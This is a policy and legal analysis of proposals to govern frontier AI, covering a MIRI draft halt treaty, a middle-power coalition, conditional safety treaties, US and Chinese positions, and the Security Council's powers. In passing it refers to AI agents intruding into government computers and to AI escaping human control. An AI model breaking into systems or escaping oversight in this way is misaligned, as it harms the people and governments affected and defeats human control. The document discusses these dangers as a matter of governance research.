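Timing is the greater difficulty. Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance in 1939 and became allies only after the German invasion of 1941. The Chinese alliance likewise formed years after Japan had occupied Manchuria. According to MIRI, a coalition that waited for superintelligence to attack would be too late. The halt might also need to last for decades, while the longest-lived alliance on MIRI's list lasted about ten years. Finally, people under attack gain little from the invading army, whereas governments can gain growth and military strength from AI right up to the point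 of disaster.

The analogy shows how much fear the agreement requires. In the scenario MIRI finds plausible, either Washington or Beijing is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### An agreement among middle powers

Middle powers could try to act before the superpowers are ready, and another draft, a binding agreement among middle powers, is designed for that situation. Its premise is that these countries cannot win a race to superintelligence and that none of them alone can make a superpower stop. Each might therefore side with the United States or China and hope for the best, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager" in the draft.

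A middle power that relies on an allied superpower will survive as an independent state only if the superpower keeps control of the superintelligence it builds, which the ally can do little to ensure. The superpower must then respect the ally's sovereignty when nobody could force it to. If the ally gave each a 70% chance, its odds would be about even (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The drafters conclude that most middle powers would do better to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

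Forethought, a research organisation, instead advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and build what powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots and semiconductors. It advises those with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to strike back after an attack. Later, it says, middle powers should try to ensure that superintelligence refuses to crush them. This strategy improves the odds that a superpower will respect its allies, but it would not protect them if the superpower lost control of its AI.

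The middle-power agreement leaves the technical rules to a separate verification scheme, for which it suggests Articles IV to IX of MIRI's text. Its own articles are meant to get other states to accept such a scheme. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. They would also agree on a series of red lines for AI research, each with a penalty fixed in advance. As a state outside the scheme crossed more of these lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

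All members would take each step together. This is meant to let a superpower know beforehand what consequences it will face for crossing a line, and to spread any retaliation across the group. Without this rule, China or the United States could single out the most exposed member and punish it until the others gave way.

The agreement also has a self-defence clause, under which members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This would let them claim a right to use force, though the legality of that claim is doubtful and is discussed in a later section. Few middle powers could attack a data centre in the United States or China without risking a war they would lose, so the coalition would have to rely mainly on the economic steps.

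The agreement takes effect only once its members represent at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so a country could sign early without provoking a superpower on its own. By rough 2024 figures, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea together have about 10% of world GDP but less than 4% of world population. The European Union and India together would meet both conditions. The population requirement therefore makes India, or a large number of smaller developing countries, much more important than their role in AI would suggest.

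After that, the drafters expect each new member to draw in others, because staying out becomes more costly as the coalition grows. If one superpower joined, it could direct the economic pressure at the other. A later section covers whether enough states would join and whether the pressure would work.

The penalties, and above all the clause on self-defence, break with established international practice. The drafters admit this but reply that AI is unlike nuclear weapons. They argue that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, while a state that automated AI research could pull further ahead of its rivals until none could resist it. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that governments would accept the consequences. The drafters also warn that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach.

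This agreement would require fear of AI mainly among middle powers, whose governments would have to be worried enough to accept losing trade with their largest partners, possibly for years. At first, the superpowers would need to fear isolation, but not necessarily AI.

### Treaties that ask less of governments

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which training would stop only if a model failed to satisfy its examiners. They reviewed earlier proposals and found compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Under their treaty, AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it as technology changed.

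The institutes would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the risk was acceptable. If the developer failed to do so, its government would have to make it pause. Accredited auditors would check the company's security and management, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. The rules would ideally cover military models as well. Unlike some other proposals, this one would not let an international laboratory build systems forbidden to everyone else. The United States and China would both have to join.

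The main objection is that tests cannot prove a model safe. The UK's own institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the science is immature, so they would combine tests with audits and allow institutes to demand a safety case, a developer's documented argument that risks stay below a set level. This helps because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But nobody will order the pause if a model has an ability that neither the tests nor the safety case reveals.

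There is also the practical problem that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the United States and China would have to accept each other's results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

Governments would not need to fear AI nearly as much to sign the treaty as to sign MIRI's agreement, because the treaty would not stop any project that passed. Scholefield and colleagues still think public and official attitudes would have to change. They suspect governments will respond more readily to harm that has already happened than to forecasts, so they want companies to report incidents even before there is a treaty.

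A coalition held together by trade could depend even less on fear. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that certifies states. A certified state would enforce common safety standards on its companies and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Developers would need a licence for large training runs, and cloud providers could refuse to serve anyone without one.

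European states could lead a coalition on this model, open to any country that met its standards. They could build on the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market and puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a special risk category. Foreign companies would have a commercial reason to comply, and a government could join to protect its exports even if it did not believe in superintelligence.

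Control over market access gives a coalition little influence over a model that is not yet on sale, such as the one behind the Medicare intrusion. Licences for training would address this, but only in states that had joined. Scholefield and colleagues think trade restrictions would be a powerful incentive if leading AI states such as the United States and China adopted them. A European coalition would have to begin without those states.

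The stricter designs need more fear, and they need it in more powerful governments:

| | US–China halt | Middle-power agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Open certification coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States and China | Middle powers | Must include the United States and China | Any willing states; European states could lead |
| Trigger | Both founders agree to a halt | Members reach 20% of world GDP and population; penalties follow red lines | A model exceeds the compute threshold; a pause follows if its risk is unacceptable | A state meets the standards for certification |
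| Main duties | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations, gather chips in declared sites, restrict research | Accept a verification scheme and apply trade measures together | Test and audit large models, and pause dangerous ones | Enforce safety standards and license large training runs |
| Verification | On-site inspectors, chip tracking and national intelligence | A separate scheme, such as Articles IV to IX of the US–China draft | Safety institutes, cloud reporting and inspections | An international body checks each state |
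| Penalties | Sanctions, loss of hardware, sabotage or military strikes | Export controls rising to full isolation; force in extreme cases | Governments enforce pauses at home | Loss of trade in AI products |
| Path to wider membership | Access to chips for members, pressure on outsiders | Staying out costs more as membership grows | Shared benefits and trade incentives | Open to any state that meets the standards |
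| Fear of AI required | Very high in Washington or Beijing, with serious doubt in the other | High in middle powers | Moderate, perhaps after a serious incident | Low, if trade is reason enough to join |

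## The case for national control and direct talks between the leading powers

A coalition's rules would reach most frontier developers only if the United States joined, and the US government wants no international regulator of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as President Donald Trump had urged the world to do the day before. In September 2025 the US had already argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a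 centralised AI rulebook*.

Russia also favours national control. Its deputy ambassador told the September 2026 meeting that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus.

### The US government's reasoning

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives a fuller version of the American argument. Kratsios said that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". A country short of doctors might accept a diagnostic tool that a country with plenty would refuse, so a single world standard would be wrong for one of them. Kratsios prefers to update existing laws sector by sector, so that companies can predict the rules.

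Governments need expertise to do this. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that Kratsios told the Council countries should build their own capacity to understand and use the technology. In India he advised them to start by buying the best components available while their own companies learn to make some of them. He offered American loans for poorer countries, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

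This advice also suits American exporters. Kratsios promised buyers that the infrastructure would be theirs, but the US government keeps some control over how they use it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese customers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The United States supports international dialogue as long as it does not "drift towards global governance", Kratsios told the Council, according to dpa-AFX. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the administration saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). American officials were already discussing joint responses to certain security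 threats with allies. On this view, an international body could help governments compare their tests, but it could not tell an American company to stop training a model.

Kratsios thinks a regulator with that power would do harm. He argues that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that people could use controls introduced in the name of safety for "tyrannical control". He cites nuclear power as a warning, saying that fear held it back for decades. But national regulators license nuclear reactors, and no world body does, so if nuclear power is overregulated, it shows that governments can overregulate on their own.

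The administration also sees AI as a race with China. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins in AI "wins", and that the United States was ahead "by a lot", MeriTalk reports. At his September summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has argued that American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

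This argument is strongest against a rule that only one side obeys. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped and China cheated, the American lead would last only about six months. The argument is much weaker against a rule that inspectors can enforce in both countries, because such a rule would slow China as well as the United States. The disagreement is therefore partly about verification, which the administration has discussed much less than sovereignty.

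### Arguments that do not depend on American interests

A government with no AI industry could also have good reasons to oppose a world regulator, including the risk that it would entrench the states that ran it. The vetoes in the Council and in MIRI's draft treaty would let a few governments escape rules they had made for everyone else. Other countries might give up frontier AI for good while the states in charge continued secret projects.

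A bad world regulator would also be harder to escape than a bad national one. If one country's rules are foolish or oppressive, researchers can leave and voters can see that their neighbours do better. Neither is possible if the same rules apply everywhere. How much this matters depends on what the regulator may do. A body that inspects data centres and publishes its findings has far less power to abuse than one that decides who may train a model. Going without international rules would not spread power more evenly, because the United States and China would still control most frontier AI.

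Governments may also write the rules before they understand the technology. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to match a given model. At that rate, a developer could after three years match a model trained at the illustrative resolution's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 3³), and would not need a licence. The rule would still burden companies doing harmless work above the threshold.

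A national parliament can correct a mistake like this by passing a new law, but in the Council, a permanent member that benefited from the mistake could veto the correction. This is a good argument for giving any international rule an end date, or for letting technical experts revise its thresholds. It is not a reason for governments to wait until they understand AI. Countries can try different rules for AI in schools and copy whatever works, but some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, would be too great to learn from afterwards.

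### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after the Council meeting, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

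It added to earlier steps that Kratsios listed for the Council. The government had worked with frontier developers to test new models, set up clearing houses where companies could coordinate repairs to security flaws, and clarified which existing laws cover harmful uses of AI. Trump has said the government will watch the technology and could use its existing law-enforcement powers when necessary.

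One advantage of this approach is speed. Most of the leading American developers signed the accord on the same day, which no treaty could match. Another is that outside auditors may find problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. But the accord carries no penalty and gives no one the power to stop a company, even if an auditor found it training a dangerous model without adequate controls. A company could also withdraw when a rival pulled ahead, which is when its promises would matter most. Chinese developers and new American ones have made no promises under the accord.

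National control could be much stricter than this. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such a law would bind the companies that build much of the world's frontier AI, and it would not need foreign consent. The accord's weakness therefore reflects what the present administration wants, and a different Congress could ask for more. The race with China would remain the main argument against doing so.

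### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The US administration rejects global governance but has been willing to discuss AI with China, its main rival. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the first dialogue took place in September 2026 during a round of trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

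Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council also announced the dialogue and the channel, but called the former an "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text used only "AI".

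The difference in names is minor as long as both governments mean AI in general. But if they ever negotiate limits, a ban on "super intelligence" might cover either a hypothetical system or every chatbot on the market. Neither version of the sentence announcing the channel defines "incidents", so an official in Washington or Beijing would have to decide whether an escaped agent was serious enough to report to a rival.

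On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments emphasised different things afterwards. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes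 that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would check it. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave the choice of each target to software, or might have to approve every strike, and both would count as human involvement. Xi and the previous US president, Joe Biden, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The later understanding covers more decisions but is vaguer about what each side must do.

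The two governments had confirmed the next formal dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. The presidents talked in Shenzhen within the promised month, but their conversation lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and energy, so it fell well short of the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had described.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior negotiators who already meet often, but either side could cancel a meeting about AI safety because of a quarrel over tariffs or chips. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The summit went ahead anyway, which is some evidence that the two governments can keep talking about AI while they compete over it.

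### The countries outside the room

Two governments cannot consent on behalf of the other 191 UN members. António Guterres told the Council on 24 November that the UN's dialogue on AI governance gives every country a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants countries to agree on baselines for frontier AI and on ways to verify risks. In the same debate, India's ambassador warned that new technology must not deepen inequalities, as ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports.

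China makes a similar complaint even though it is one of the two governments in the talks. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September that "certain major Powers" were trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and invited other countries to join China's own initiative on global AI governance, according to dpa-AFX. China's participation in the bilateral talks therefore does not indicate that it shares the American objection to global rules.

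The Medicare intrusion shows how smaller countries could lose out. Australia would have learned nothing from an alert channel between Washington and Beijing about an American AI agent in its government's computers. National control protects a country from other countries' AI only if those countries' governments regulate it well.

The United States has the same problem with AI built elsewhere. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* points out that Kratsios did not explain how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered abroad with AI's help, or from a self-replicating cyberattack. It adds that a race to superintelligence could cause a war, since the country in second place would have a strong incentive to cripple the leading country's programme.

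An incident channel could reduce that last danger. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But the channel would not make an escape less likely, because both governments could report every incident and still train more dangerous systems.

Supporters of bilateral talks can accept all this and reply that such talks are a first step toward a wider rule, and that neither route can achieve much without the United States and China. Officials who have never compared their tests are unlikely to accept each other's inspectors. Even MIRI's sketch of a path to a complete halt begins with limited promises and secure channels between the two governments. The Council has also sometimes endorsed agreements that a few powers had negotiated first.

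*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes close to this, but it would not oblige any developer to use them. If the two governments agreed on minimum tests, they could publish them and invite other countries to adopt them. They could also keep the tests to themselves and use them to protect their own companies, in which case the bilateral route would produce the entrenchment that critics fear from a world regulator.

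## Does the Council have the legal power to regulate AI development?

If the United States and China agreed on minimum tests for frontier AI, the Security Council could make those tests compulsory everywhere with one resolution, provided the UN Charter gives it that power. The Council has never tried to regulate AI development, and no court has considered whether it could. There is precedent for much of what such a resolution would need, but little for worldwide inspections or automatic penalties.

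AI's novelty does not in itself prevent the Council from regulating it. Security Council Report explains that the Charter's rules on peace and security depend on the effects of an act, whatever technology produces them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, reasoned similarly in 1996 when it held that the rules on the use of force apply to every kind of weapon.

### Whether AI development can threaten the peace

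The Charter lets the Council act on a "threat to the peace". The governments that wrote it in 1945 were thinking mainly of one state attacking another, but the Council has since read the phrase much more broadly. In 1966 it imposed sanctions on Rhodesia after finding that the white-minority regime there threatened the peace, although Rhodesia had not invaded anyone.

After the Cold War, the Council broadened its use of "threat to the peace" more quickly. In January 1992 its members declared that instability with economic, social, humanitarian or ecological causes had become a threat to peace, and that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was also a threat. Two months later the Council applied the phrase to Libya's failure to renounce terrorism, after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. In September 2001 it described every act of international terrorism as a threat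 to the peace. Chatham House notes that the Council's 2004 finding on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons followed the 1992 declaration.

In 2014 the Council extended the phrase to a disease, determining in Resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" threatened international peace and security. Members feared that the epidemic would cause unrest in the worst-affected countries and undo years of work to rebuild Liberia and Sierra Leone after their civil wars. Nobody had broken any law by starting the outbreak, so the Council can find a threat to the peace without finding that anyone acted unlawfully.

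Resolution 2177 is a better precedent for finding that AI threatens international peace than for imposing rules on it, because the Council did not invoke Chapter VII and mostly called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions. The Council was even more cautious about COVID-19, which Resolution 2532 of 2020 described as "likely to endanger" international peace. That is the language of Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. A Council divided over AI might choose the same words, which would not provide a basis for sanctions.

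Supporters of a finding on AI could base it on dangers the Council already recognises. Its existing findings on terrorism and proliferation would cover terrorists who used AI to make a biological weapon. Supporters could also point to the risk that an escaped AI agent or a race to superintelligence might start a war between states, which is close to what the UN Charter's drafters feared in 1945. None of these grounds would require the Council to decide whether AI could permanently escape human control, on which its members would probably disagree.

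The worst harms from AI are still forecasts, but Article 39 does not require the Council to wait for them. It lists a threat to the peace separately from a breach of the peace, and Article 1 of the Charter includes the "prevention" of threats among the UN's purposes. No terrorist group had a nuclear weapon when the Council adopted Resolution 1540, but there was already some evidence of the danger. A Japanese cult had killed people in Tokyo with sarin gas in 1995, and the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed in early 2004 to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The AI intrusions of June and July 2026 could serve as similar evidence, although they are weaker.

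Security Council Report argues that the Council should try to anticipate technological dangers, because they may become visible only once a technology is widely used and harder to contain. This advice is sensible, but it would apply to almost any new technology, so it does not help the Council decide which ones threaten the peace. A finding that AI does so would be more convincing after an inquiry. Article 34 lets the Council investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and it could ask the UN's scientific panel on AI for evidence. So far, however, members have failed to secure even regular analytical reports on new technology from the Secretary-General.

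The Council's discretion has an outer limit. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals judges examined his argument and rejected it in 1995. They accepted that the Council's judgement is largely political, but held that it must still keep within the Charter's purposes and principles. A finding of a threat to the peace would easily pass that test if it were limited to models that could help people start a pandemic, but it might fail if it covered all AI.

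AI developers mostly act within the law, but this is only a limited obstacle to regulation because the Council has restricted legal trade before. In 1998 it restricted the trade in Angolan diamonds because the proceeds were funding a civil war. That war had already begun, however, whereas the Council would be restricting the AI industry before any conflict.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that the Charter's drafters designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct it can trace. Private companies and opaque AI systems fit this model badly. That need not stop the Council from finding a threat to peace, since it made such a finding about the Ebola outbreak. It is a bigger problem for sanctions, because the Council has to know whose conduct it is punishing. The Center therefore wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to threats under Article 39.

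Lawyers have so far written little that helps settle whether the Council has the power to regulate AI development. Much of the recent legal writing deals with cyberattacks or autonomous weapons and barely covers the training of general-purpose models. Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* found no comprehensive legal analysis even of how Resolution 1540 applies to AI.

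### What resolutions 1373 and 1540 require

Finding a threat to the peace would let the Council use Chapter VII, but regulating AI would also require the power to impose general duties. The Council expanded its work in the 1990s by administering territories, setting up war crimes tribunals and deciding questions of borders and compensation. Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that this work was still tied to restoring peace after particular conflicts, and that the Council first created general and abstract duties in 2001.

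The UN Security Council imposed binding obligations on all states in Resolution 1373 (2001), which it adopted unanimously seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September. In the preamble, it found that international terrorism is a threat to international peace and security. Paragraph 1 requires every state to suppress the financing of terrorism. States must make it a crime for their nationals, or anyone on their territory, to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and they must freeze terrorists' assets without delay. Under paragraph 2, they must also deny terrorists safe haven, bring them to justice, control borders and warn other states of attacks. Paragraph 3 only "calls upon" states to cooperate further and join the relevant treaties, so it is a recommendation.

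Paragraph 6 set up a committee of all the Council's members to monitor the resolution. It also called on states to report to the committee within 90 days, as the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) records. The duties have no end date. The Council did not define terrorism, so each government was left to decide whom its new laws would cover.

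Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) has a similar structure. Its preamble finds a threat to peace, and paragraph 1 then forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against making, acquiring or using such weapons, or attempting or helping to do so. The word "appropriate" gives each government some choice over how to write these laws.

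Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 comes closest to industrial regulation. It requires states to account for and secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, guard the places that hold them, police their borders and control exports. Paragraph 4 set up a committee for two years and called for a first report within six months. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the Council extended the committee's mandate in 2006 and several times since. Paragraph 5 protects states' rights and duties under the existing treaties on these weapons.

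Neither resolution sets a penalty for a state that does not comply. In paragraph 11 of Resolution 1540, the Council says only that it intends to monitor the results and take further decisions if necessary. The two resolutions therefore support a duty to pass national laws much better than they support automatic sanctions.

### The dispute over Council legislation

Critics accept that the Council can order states to end a crisis but deny that it can write general law. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, treats general and abstract duties as the defining feature of legislation. Such duties bind all states and apply to an open-ended class of cases instead of one dispute. He calls it revolutionary to claim that the Council has become a legislator, because lawyers had long agreed that no international legislature existed.

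The critics can point to Article 26 of the Charter, which makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments but says these plans are "to be submitted" to UN members. This suggests the drafters wanted states to decide such rules for themselves. A Council resolution also denies the 178 UN members outside the Council the chance to argue for changes or refuse to join, a chance they would have with a treaty.

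Several governments raised these concerns before the Council adopted Resolution 1540. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, lists Algeria, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Nepal, Pakistan, South Korea and Switzerland. India warned that Council legislation could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Switzerland said it could accept the Council legislating only in exceptional circumstances and to meet an urgent need. The United Kingdom replied that the resolution was not legislation and would support existing treaties through cooperation. Algeria and Pakistan, both on the Council at the time, voted for the resolution despite their doubts.

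The argument that the Council has this power rests partly on the Charter's wording. Under Article 39 the Council decides what measures to take to "maintain or restore" peace, and maintaining peace can mean acting before a crisis. The judges in the Tadić case confirmed that the measures listed in Article 41, such as cutting rail and radio links, are only examples, and used this reasoning to uphold the creation of a criminal court, which the article does not mention. But critics can also cite the decision, because the judges observed that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense.

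Practice also favours the Council. How parties apply a treaty helps show what it means, and all fifteen members voted for both resolutions. Talmon, who takes a middle position, accepts that the Council can legislate on international peace and security if its rules are proportionate to the threat, but thinks they will work only if most states support them.

Wang denies that the Council has acquired legislative power but still considers the two existing resolutions binding. He classes them as *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for an improper purpose, but says they do not exceed the Council's powers. This position is awkward because courts normally treat misuse of power as a reason to annul an act. Still, his acceptance of the resolutions as binding shows how firmly established they have become, even among critics.

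According to Wang, the Council learned from the dispute over Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided legislation in the past decade. The main exceptions concern terrorism. Resolution 2178 of 2014 requires states to criminalize travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Resolution 2396 of 2017 requires them to collect data on airline passengers, for which the UN's aviation agency and the airlines had already developed technical standards.

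The Council has often borrowed its general rules from earlier agreements. It took much of Resolution 1373 from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified, and it wrote Resolution 1540 to fill gaps left by three widely accepted weapons treaties. If the United States and China published common tests for frontier AI, the Council could base its rules on those. No treaty currently limits the training of frontier models, so without such tests the Council would have to invent the rules itself, and it would be much harder to answer the charge that fifteen states were legislating for the rest.

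Governments that favour national control can also cite Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The United States or Russia could argue that a permanent duty to license AI developers is not an enforcement measure. The best reply is that training a model is not essentially domestic if the model can break into another government's computers, as one did in Australia.

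Resolution 1373 has imposed general rules on states for more than twenty years, so it is hard to argue that the Council can never make such rules. It could probably make them for AI if it credibly found that AI threatened international peace. An end date would strengthen the Council's case, because the resolution would look more like an emergency measure that gives states time to negotiate a treaty.

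### Companies and state-run projects

A rule on AI has to reach companies. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022. He thinks the divide between public and private power may matter more than the one between East and West. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2010 that the Council can address demands to non-state groups, so the Council could address AI developers directly, though it would still need governments to enforce its demands.

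The United States would probably need a new law to carry out a Council decision that required licences for AI training. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president apply Council sanctions to economic dealings with foreign countries, whereas a licence might cover an American company training a model in Texas. If Congress refused to pass such a law, the United States would be in breach of its Charter duties, but the company would not break American law by training without a licence.

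The Council would face another problem if it copied the wording of Resolution 1540. A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This exempts, for example, a contractor that builds warheads for the US government. An AI developer with a defence contract could claim the same exemption, and perhaps so could any developer with a government licence. The rule would not cover national laboratories or military projects.

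The permanent members had good reason to want that definition in 2004. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text narrowed from a broad initiative against proliferation to a code that all five could accept. The resolution restrained terrorists and traffickers but left the nuclear powers' arsenals alone. A similar resolution on AI would address misuse by criminals, but not a government's loss of control over its own system.

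Resolution 1540 already has some bearing on AI. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, notes that an autonomous AI system could count as a "means of delivery" if it were specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. She argues that the resolution does not cover dual-use AI, meaning systems with both peaceful and harmful uses, and wants the Council to extend it. She may overstate the gap. States must also control "related materials", which include technology on their national control lists that could help someone design or produce these weapons, so a government could bring certain AI models within the existing rule by listing them. The laws that paragraph 2 requires states to pass would already apply to a person who used any AI model to make a biological weapon.

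Nicolini considers two ways for the Council to fill the remaining gap: revising Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Nicolini does not mention that the choice depends on the danger being regulated. Revising Resolution 1540 would suit rules on AI that helps terrorists obtain weapons. A rule on losing control of AI would need its own resolution, because an accident during training involves neither a terrorist nor a banned weapon.

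Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, suggests that the major users of military AI each promise to keep humans responsible for decisions, and that the Council endorse these promises in a resolution. The Council did something similar in 1995, when it took note of the nuclear powers' security assurances to other states. The promises would cover state-run projects, which a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would not, but each government would decide how much to promise.

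### Article 103 and the courts

Article 103 gives the Council's orders priority indirectly. It ranks a member's duties under the Charter above its duties "under any other international agreement", and one of those Charter duties is to carry out the Council's decisions. Recommendations create no duty, so a state that followed one could not rely on Article 103 in the same way.

Libya tested this rule after the Lockerbie bombing. It argued that a 1971 treaty on aviation security let it try the two suspects at home, and asked the ICJ to protect that right. While the judges were considering the request, the Council ordered Libya to surrender the men. In April 1992 the ICJ refused the request. It held that the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the 1971 treaty, but left open the final legal effect of the resolution. The parties dropped the case in 2003 before the court ruled on it.

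Article 103 would matter less for trade in chips than for investment, because world trade rules already contain an exception for action that members take under the Charter to maintain peace. Without Article 103, the foreign owner of a data centre might claim compensation under an investment treaty for a forced shutdown. The article does not cover private contracts, because they are not international agreements. The Council has therefore told states in some sanctions resolutions to block claims over contracts that the sanctions prevent companies from performing. A resolution on AI would need a similar clause.

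This priority has limits. Most lawyers agree that the Council cannot order states to violate peremptory norms, the few rules that no state may break, such as the bans on genocide and torture. National constitutions are a more practical obstacle, because Article 103 settles conflicts between treaties but does not require a judge in Berlin or Washington to ignore the national constitution.

European courts have struck down measures that put Council decisions into effect. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a Council committee had listed as a supporter of terrorism. He had been unable to see or challenge the evidence against him. The court reviewed only the EU law that carried out the Council's decision, not the decision itself. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down British freezing orders because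 Parliament had not authorised ministers to go so far. Gordon, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*, says such rulings support the view that the Council has sometimes overreached. The Council responded to the criticism by appointing an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

An AI company that lost its licence, or whose supplier had to stop serving it, could bring a similar case. Inspectors' evidence might contain commercial secrets or intelligence that governments would not want to show the company. States would therefore need a fair way for companies to challenge decisions, or their own courts might stop them from carrying out the resolution.

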